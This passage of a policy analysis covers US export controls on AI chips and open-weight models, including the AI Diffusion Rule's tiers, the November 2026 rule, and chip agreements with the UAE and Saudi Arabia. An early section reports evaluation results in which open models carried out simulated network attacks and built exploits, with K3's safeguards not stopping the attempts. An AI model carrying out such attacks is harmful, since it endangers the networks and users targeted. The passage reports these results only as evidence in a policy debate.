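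Many more people now use open-weight models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Open-weight models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used them when it fought off an attack.

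The risks have grown too, and there is now direct evidence of them for cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed all 32 steps without help in one attempt. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open model, and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

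There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The simulated network had no defenders, a deliberately planted way in and no penalty for setting off alarms. Four closed models already available to the public had completed the same exercise, so K3's ability was not new. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer of a closed model can cut off an attacker's access, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

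Nobody has measured the benefits and risks of open weights on a common scale. BIS made a judgement in 2025, when the best open models were much weaker at hacking than they are now. That judgement may still be right, since defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but it needs to be reconsidered. NTIA's method would require someone to decide how much cyber ability is too much, and the tests needed to answer that question already exist.

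### BIS's practice towards published information

The premise about BIS's general practice has changed least. BIS still leaves published technology outside the EAR, and free-speech law would make that hard to change. This practice explains why BIS started from an exemption, but it is not much of a reason in itself to think the exemption was wise.

The Commerce Department, BIS's parent, has already departed from past practice on closed models at short notice. The AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted online access, but Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers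 worldwide. The order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers. An order to the developer of an open model would have to arrive before the weights were published, because the developer could not switch off copies that others had downloaded.

### Two opposite objections to the exemption

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objected that the promise to keep watching open weights was already a threat to the people who develop them. Developers might worry because training a large model is expensive, and a company that plans to publish one needs to know that it will still be allowed to when training ends. BIS had also just shown that it could act quickly by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented.

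But NTIA had written that restrictions on access to models would impose substantial burdens and "should require significant evidence of risk". A promise never to intervene, whatever future models could do, would have been reckless. American companies also kept publishing models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. These releases are weak evidence against Cato's point, because BIS had by then announced that it would withdraw the rule. I think Cato was right about the uncertainty, but I think the remedy is a clearer threshold, because developers who knew which test results would trigger a restriction could plan around them.

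Critics on the other side objected that the exemption left open the main route by which powerful models spread. Publishing a model's weights has every effect that BIS feared from a single leak, and it gives everyone access at once. On this view, the control guarded against theft but left any developer free to release the weights deliberately.

One article in the online journal Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Another article in the journal argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China and would shift the world towards Chinese models. BIS had used a similar argument for not controlling models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It reasoned that a control would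 be ineffective because these models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

Foreign supply is now the best argument for the exemption, ahead of the four that BIS gave. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. If the United States had forbidden its own companies to publish in 2026, the best open models would still have been available to everyone. This argument shows only that a restriction by the United States alone would achieve little at current levels of ability. It doesn't rule out a restriction shared with other countries, but that would have to include China or apply only to models better than any that Chinese developers had published.

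US chip policy may even have encouraged Chinese companies to release their model weights. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, export controls have left Chinese labs short of computing power. An open release lets hosting companies elsewhere run the model on their own chips, so the developer can reach customers it could not serve itself. An allied developer that lost its chip supply after training a model would have the same incentive.

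### US policy on open models since July 2025

The Trump administration encouraged open-weight models as well as leaving them alone. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, let developers decide whether to release their models and called on the federal government to create a supportive environment for open ones. The reasoning was partly about foreign policy, since American models may become the standard if companies and universities around the world build on them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes Washington as seeing geostrategic value in advanced open models.

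In 2026 the government began to intervene in model releases, but the models were closed. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the government's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The order to Anthropic was one of these. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of customers, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

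An executive order in June set up a more regular process. According to HSF Kramer, this is a voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" that lasts up to 30 days and focuses on advanced cyber abilities. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. On 4 August the White House privately presented the details to the leading AI companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies and that the White House has no plans to publish it.

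*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that draws on the American press, says developers submit a model before release only if it is closed, American and shows "state-of-the-art" cyber ability on benchmarks. Companies and the White House may disagree about what that phrase means, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very likely have to take part. Open-weight models might also face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

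How voluntary the framework is remains in dispute. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only, which is plausible after what happened to Anthropic in June. If so, the framework gives American developers an incentive to release their weights, much as the January 2025 rule did, because only companies that keep their weights private may have to wait for the government.

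The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. One is that a safety review of an open model would be ineffective because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. This seems weak to me, because a review can also measure what the model can do, which is most useful to know when nobody can withdraw the model later. NTIA had asked for testing before publication for much the same reason. Tech Policy Press likewise argues that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk, although it calls banning them a terrible idea.

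The more convincing reason is competition with China. Tech Brew quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that the administration is "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wants the whole planet to prefer it. The exemption also makes little difference for now if the most capable open models are Chinese, because the framework would not cover those anyway.

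### Signs of change in autumn 2026

The clearest pressure for restrictions is aimed at Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested export controls and other limits on them in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. The proposals would make it harder for Americans to use models published by Chinese developers, but would not stop American or allied developers from publishing their own. Their purpose is at least partly commercial.

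Some people close to the government are less enthusiastic about open models in general. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, has called them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in more advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and that a healthy mix of open and closed models would help defensive tools spread. Ball's objection is economic, and his employer mostly sells closed models, but his view is notable because he was an architect of the administration's early AI policy.

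Official policy has hardly changed. In August the White House listed fifteen technologies as critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). By 13 October the review framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). In November BIS removed its control on closed weights, along with the text that had exempted open ones.

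A sudden jump in the cyber abilities of open models could change this, as the reported condition in the review framework implies. So far, though, Washington has shown no desire to use chip exports to make allied developers accept release limits. If it asked a lab in Paris or Abu Dhabi to withhold its weights, it would be asking for something it does not ask of OpenAI or Google.

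## Which countries need a US licence for chips, from the 2025 tiers to the November 2026 rule

BIS can set conditions on a chip shipment only when the shipment needs a licence. Until January 2025, shipments to most allied buyers didn't need one. The AI Diffusion Rule then required a licence, at least on paper, to send chips of the H100's class to any country. Its exceptions and quotas treated countries very differently, and people soon spoke of three tiers: 18 close allies, the countries under a US arms embargo, and everyone else.

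### The 18 allies

The allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose places whose governments took steps against diversion (passing chips on to forbidden users) and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

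A company in one of these places could buy as many chips as it liked without applying for a licence, under License Exception AIA, the same exception that covered closed weights. Its headquarters and ultimate parent had to be in listed countries too. Before the first shipment, the owner of the chips had to sign a certificate agreeing to get BIS's authorisation before:

- passing the chips to a company headquartered or located outside the listed countries;
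- passing them to any user, or for any use, that the EAR prohibits; or
- renting out computing to train closed models of 10^26 operations or more for companies headquartered or located outside the listed countries.

One certificate covered all later purchases. With each shipment, the supplier only had to tell the buyer in writing that it was using the exception.

These promises were modest, but they would have applied to many companies that had never needed BIS's approval to buy a chip. For example, a German cloud company would have needed permission to move servers from Berlin to a subsidiary in Poznań, because Poland was not on the list. The certificate did not restrict what a buyer did with its own models. It also applied only to the owner of the chips, so a Paris lab that rented computing power would not have signed one and would have noticed the rule only through its cloud provider's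 terms.

The Paris branch of a Swiss bank could not use the exception because Switzerland was not on the list, so it needed a licence. The regulation contained conflicting rules on how BIS would review the application. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any shipment going to France. Another applied the middle group's quotas to any company headquartered in one of that group's countries, such as Switzerland.

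### Quotas for the middle group

The middle group included every country that was neither on the list nor under an arms embargo. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were all in it. How a buyer in these countries got its chips depended on how many it wanted.

For small orders, BIS created License Exception Low Processing Performance. Each buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year without a licence:

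26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to get the chips directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within the limit. Exporters had to notify BIS of shipments above 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume to approve them until the country reached its quota of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

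790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Once a country reached its quota, BIS would refuse further licences. India and Iceland had the same quota. It limited the number of chips installed at any one time, so a country could replace chips that it had lost, broken or sold abroad. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count. Under the regulation, BIS was to add up the chips it had licensed, so the small licence-free orders seem not to have counted towards the quota. BIS could double the quota of a country whose government gave Washington satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips.

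Each application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, and the licence would normally last one year instead of the usual four. A supplier with a long contract would therefore have had to reapply to BIS every year, which would have let the agency change its terms each time.

### How much training a quota allowed

Suppose a country put its whole quota into one cluster and ran it at 40 percent of peak speed. The cluster would perform:

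50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations a second.

A cluster using a middle-group country's full chip quota would reach 10^26 operations in about 5 million seconds, or just under two months. The quota therefore did not stop such a country from training a model at the compute threshold for BIS's control on weights. But a country that used its quota this way would have had no licensed chips left for its other companies until 2028.

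The quota was more limiting for anyone trying to match the leading American companies. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, which would have occupied the same cluster for almost ten months. BIS expected the largest clusters to keep growing, and said that the quotas would let buyers in the middle group develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

Open-weight developers have needed much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that roughly matched Grok 4, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 1,700 H100s running at 40 percent of peak could do this in about 100 days. So one company in India or Poland could, in principle, have trained a model with that much compute on a single year's licence-free allowance. In practice, it would have needed more chips for experiments, failed runs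 and serving its users, and few developers are as efficient as Moonshot. Still, quotas designed around the largest training runs give BIS little control over developers who can build strong models with much smaller runs.

### Validated data centres

A company that wanted more chips than the quota allowed could apply to become a validated end user. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule divided it into two types.

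Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries with one authorisation. They could keep no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside these 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A French cloud company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could have placed up to 25,000 of them in the middle group, with at most 7,000 in Brazil. It would have had to give BIS 180 days' notice before exporters shipped chips to a new site.

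National status was also open to companies from the middle group. Each company with this status had a ceiling in each country, and the ceiling rose every quarter until 2027. A country could have several such companies, and their chips did not count towards the country's quota.

| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
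| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 days |
| One country, with its quota doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 73 days |
| National validated end user, late 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| National validated end user, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 11 days |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 9 days |

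The ceilings equal very round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably set them as chip counts and converted them afterwards. It aimed to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need.

By 2027, one validated company in Abu Dhabi could have held more than six times the ordinary quota for the entire UAE. But the company could qualify only if the UAE government had an arrangement with Washington, and BIS could revoke its status if either government ended that arrangement. Doubling a country's quota also required assurances from its government. A middle-group country that wanted many more chips therefore had to negotiate with the US government, which is also how the UAE and Saudi Arabia have since obtained theirs.

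### What a validated owner had to accept

Supplement 10 to Part 748 of the EAR listed the conditions in 19 numbered paragraphs. Many covered physical and computer security. A data centre could have no windows around its servers, for example, and needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The owner had to report all its advanced chips to BIS twice a year, site by site, and open its records when BIS asked. An applicant for national status also had to show it could prove the chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to travel between them and secure servers nearby.

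The owner also had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, follow American rules on investing in China even if it was not an American company, and avoid ties with the armed forces or intelligence services of certain countries. It had to make sure that nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression.

Several conditions were about AI models themselves. Without BIS's authorisation, a validated owner could not train a closed model of 10^26 operations or more outside the listed countries, or rent out its computing to companies from unlisted countries for that purpose. It could still fine-tune such a model using up to 25 percent of the original number of training operations, sell access to finished models, and rent out computing to run them. This restriction explains how BIS could offer an Emirati company enough chips to reach the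 threshold in days, since the company could have used them for almost anything except training a model that large.

None of the 19 paragraphs restricted the publication of weights. Paragraph 8 let an owner send the weights of a controlled model only to certain facilities, which could have inadvertently barred posting them on a public website, but the supplement's closing sentence exempted intentional publication from all of the supplement's conditions. BIS was evidently willing to use chip supply to govern who trained large models and where they kept the weights, but it deliberately left publication unrestricted.

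### Countries under an arms embargo

The AI Diffusion Rule left the strict policy for Macau and country group D:5 unchanged. The group has more than 20 members, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS would by default deny licences for buyers in these places, and for companies from these places operating in any other country. These buyers and companies had no quota, no small-order allowance and no way to become validated end users. The main change since then came in January 2026, when BIS decided to review licence applications for certain chips for China and Macau case by case.

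### Why allies and Nvidia objected

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list, while the other 17, including Poland, Austria, Greece and Portugal, were in the middle group with quotas. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a company that had bought chips under License Exception AIA would have needed American authorisation to send them from Germany to Poland. On the day BIS released the rule, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the limits on some member states, and that the United States would benefit if the whole EU could buy American chips freely. Poland's government also objected.

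Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American companies' position abroad. Nvidia had an obvious interest in opposing it, since the quotas would have capped its sales in most countries. Finkle also complained that the rule controlled technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This was misleading, because BIS had widened an older exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go to nearly every country outside D:5 without a licence. His argument about competition was stronger, because a buyer that expects to reach a quota in two years has a reason to start looking for another supplier now. BIS could slow that search only while the alternatives were much worse.

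According to Morrison Foerster, the protests were part of the background to BIS's announcement on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it with a new regime. Exporters had been due to start complying two days later. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The second objection would apply to almost any scheme that ranked allies.

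### Eighteen months with the text still in force

BIS had promised not to enforce the rule, but it remained in force. Until November 2026, the EAR still required a licence or a valid exception to ship an H100 to Paris, and a supplier that sent one without getting the buyer's certificate was breaking the rule. Sellers could tolerate this because they mostly wanted the requirement gone. It was more of a problem for companies that relied on other parts of the rule, such as the exception for chip manufacturing or the passages that wrote BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear throughout the period whether those passages were still valid.

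The arrangement also raised doubts about whether sales to Chinese companies abroad needed a licence. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the October 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies with the worldwide one. When BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, a seller could wonder whether any requirement still covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example.

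On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that chip sales to Chinese-owned buyers needed a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences for 18 months. That figure looks a little high, as BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule less than 17 months before the May confirmation. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. In November 2026, BIS treated the requirement as already in force when it described the existing law.

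The general replacement never appeared. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule restricting chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, out of concern that companies were passing the chips on to China. Later that month, Malaysia announced that it would require a permit to re-export American AI chips from its territory. BIS still included Malaysia on the list when it acted.

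### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Like its predecessor, it was an interim final rule, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered the rule and wrote it. BIS still issues the licences, but a foreign government that wants different terms may need to talk to the White House or the Treasury. (The "super intelligence" in the title is just AI. An executive order told agencies to use the new term.)

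The rule removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips and ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed weights. The country quotas and the allies' certificates depended on the licence requirement, so they ended too. A French company can now buy H100s without a licence or any promises to BIS, as it could in 2024.

BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and still claims jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips anywhere in the world. It also restored the older licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which covers the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS was approving validated end users before the tiers existed, so it can continue to do so without the AI Diffusion Rule.

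The rule also makes it harder for companies in some countries to avoid the controls by designing their own chips. BIS already presumed that an advanced logic chip leaving a foreign factory was a controlled AI chip, unless the manufacturer could show otherwise or the designer had a suitable status. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption if the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A company in Riyadh that designed its own processor and had it made in Taiwan would therefore face more American scrutiny than a company in Munich that did the same.

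### Five new countries and the power to add others

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a US licence, though none of these countries is under a US arms embargo. BIS chose them because it thinks they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and recent press reports have given it reason to worry. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

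Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need a licence to receive chips in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. This exclusion does not cover the Gulf, so an American cloud company can now install chips in a data centre in Singapore without a licence but needs one in Abu Dhabi. A Singaporean developer could rent computing from that company without anyone applying to BIS. The developer would need a licence to own chips itself, and renting from a Singaporean provider would depend on a licence for that provider's chips.

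The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, without the agreement of Congress or the country concerned. Requiring a licence for France would no longer take a rule on the scale of the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS presents the list as one of countries where chips are unusually likely to be diverted, and it would be hard to say that of France. Adding France because a Paris lab planned to publish its weights would depart far from that stated purpose.

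BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The US might restrict imports from them, add licence requirements for chips, or lower their standing in its export control system. It might also put individual foreign companies on the Entity List, which names parties that need licences for American goods, or temporarily bar them from receiving those goods. An ally that now buys freely therefore has some reason to police its own data centres, even though its companies don't sign certificates.

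### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

In every country, including the 18 allies, chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The requirement is aimed at data centres outside the embargoed countries, although some press coverage suggests it applies to those inside them. BIS will review applications case by case.

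The limit of about 760 H100s restricts the training of the very largest models much more than that of efficient ones. At 40 percent of peak, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about seven and a half months to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could still do useful work below the limit, but it would need BIS's approval to rent enough chips in one place to compete with the largest American training runs.

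BIS adds together sites that are networked to share work and act as a single whole, as Morrison Foerster explains, so data centres cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer across several such buildings. The limit also covers chips already abroad. If a cloud company in Frankfurt imports chips for German customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer, the change of use can itself require a licence. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

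The control covers the supply of chips, so BIS did not have to declare that renting out computing is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the agency's older view, that remote access is not in itself an export, still applies, but more narrowly. The control is an important precedent because it places a condition on chips even in allied countries where buying them otherwise needs no licence. That condition concerns the customer, however, and BIS has not tried to set conditions on what a customer does with a finished model.

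### Licence requirements by country

The table shows whether a privately owned local company, with no Chinese parent and no large Chinese customers, would need to apply for a licence to buy H100s for a data centre. The position before 2025 comes from the October 2023 controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023). The middle column describes the AI Diffusion Rule as written, since BIS never enforced it.

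Only the UAE and Saudi Arabia have faced an enforced licence requirement both before and after the tiers. India would have lost the most from the tiers, because it had needed no licence before and would have had the same quota as much smaller countries, but it now needs no licence again. France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea have never had to apply for a licence for ordinary purchases, so BIS would have to create a licence requirement before it could attach conditions to their licences.

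| Country | Before 2025 | Under the January 2025 tiers | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | No, if the owner signed the certificate | No |
| Germany | No | No, if the owner signed the certificate | No |
| Canada | No | No, if the owner signed the certificate | No |
| Japan | No | No, if the owner signed the certificate | No |
| South Korea | No | No, if the owner signed the certificate | No |
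| UAE | Yes, from late 2023 | Yes, above about 1,700 H100s a year, unless validated | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, from late 2023 | Yes, above about 1,700 H100s a year, unless validated | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes, above about 1,700 H100s a year, unless validated | Yes, but not for US-owned companies |
| India | No | Yes, above about 1,700 H100s a year, unless validated | No |

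## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to in exchange for chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed US licences since late 2023 for the advanced chips they want to buy in very large numbers. American officials have used this requirement to ask for investment in the United States, weaker ties with China and tight security around the chips. None of the published terms restricts the release of model weights, although several of the agreements remain secret.

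### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs data centres and develops AI models. It used to work closely with Chinese firms, and American officials feared that China could get US technology through it. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* reports that in late 2023 G42 announced it was cutting its ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and moving to non-Chinese equipment.

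Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that the White House approved because the deal displaced Huawei. This was a real concession by G42, which had to replace working equipment and give up investments before it had any assurance of a large supply of American chips.

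The investment came with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a binding contract between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) said that it had developed the agreement in close consultation with the US and UAE governments to make sure that AI development and deployment would be "secure, trusted, and responsible". According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Of these, only the responsible AI standards would naturally include a restriction on models. The companies have not published the text, but G42 has helped release open-weight models since signing it.

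### The May 2025 partnership and the Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during the visit. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) gives the partnership's public terms in three short paragraphs. The United States would support a data-centre campus that met "robust US security standards", the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and a working group would monitor progress.

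The campus is planned to draw 5 gigawatts, starting with 1. G42 is building it, but American companies will operate the data centres, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments also promised to cooperate on checking who the customers are.

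The National (2025) reported that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Rand Corporation, estimated the full campus could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. That works out at 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Neither government has published those figures. If they are right, the UAE would control only a small part of the large amount of computing power it hosted.

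*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) described the campus as half of a dual investment, with matching Emirati money going into the United States. The UAE thus agreed to pay for data centres in both countries and for the chips.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, the day before Trump's visit to Riyadh that month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit led with a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, in energy, defence and minerals as well as technology. Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, beginning with 18,000 of its GB300 chips, but neither announcement granted a licence to export them.

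The next agreements came in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised the investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit announced an economic and defence package that included a memorandum of understanding on AI. According to the fact sheet, as quoted by the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), the memorandum would give the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". A day later, the two countries' foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* reports that the partnership builds on Saudi advantages such as land, while the *Joint Statement* (2025) from the signing refers in general terms to "shared security commitments".

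The companies announced much larger projects. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* lists a 100-megawatt data centre with the American firms AMD and Cisco, which might grow to 1 gigawatt, a 500-megawatt project with Elon Musk's xAI, and a 2-gigawatt project with the start-up Luma AI. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain also said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

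### What the November 2025 authorisations allowed

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy American chips themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the limit as the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s but does not make clear whether the companies share this total. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) puts the limit at 35,000 for each company.

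A GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly two and a half times as many as an H100. One company's allowance is therefore worth:

35,000 × 2,500 ÷ 989 ≈ 88,000 H100s.

That is well above the 50,000 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country until the end of 2027, and not far from the 100,000 that one validated company could have held in late 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for closed weights, in about 33 days. Either company could therefore train a model above that threshold if it used its chips for training instead of serving customers.

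The allowance is small compared with the announced projects, so the buyers have to keep requesting more chips. At Heim's figure of 2 kilowatts a chip, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the campus's first gigawatt. The same number is less than 6 percent of the 600,000 chips Humain wanted.

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch, and BIS was to monitor whether the companies met them. BIS has not said what the requirements are. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe them.

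### Slow deliveries and a change of rules in 2026

Chips reached the UAE more slowly than the announcements suggested. Washington reportedly approved exports to American customers there in October 2025, but AGSI notes that public details were lacking. The governments had promised to establish a working group within 30 days of the May 2025 agreement, but it first met on 26 March 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

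The UAE received its "first batch" of next-generation chips in May 2026, a year after the partnership began, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *New Deputy Assistant Secretary of Commerce Highlights Continued Momentum*. Officials have not said how many chips it contained. Microsoft already had advanced American chips in the country under earlier licences, and disclosed in November 2025 that they were equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. The campus's planned capacity for 2026 has grown from the 200 megawatts Al Otaiba expected to the 500 megawatts his embassy now gives.

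BIS then removed much of the need for licences. Its rule of 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE out of country group D:4 and into A:5, the group for close partners. Normally that would have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or organisations that the agencies fund through grants or contracts;
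- G42 and its cloud business, Core42; and
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Under this rule, Microsoft can install chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but American cloud companies that are not on the list need one. The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are approved. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check all of them, not just the purchaser. Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

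The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. (Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, but it is 6 April in both places in the regulation.) If the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep the approval. BIS did not define the term. Under any definition, a condition that a foreign government's leading AI company become a US company goes well beyond guarding a data centre.

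BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, investments in the United States and export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the change to Washington's strategy towards Iran. The rule does not address what Emirati developers may do with the models they train.

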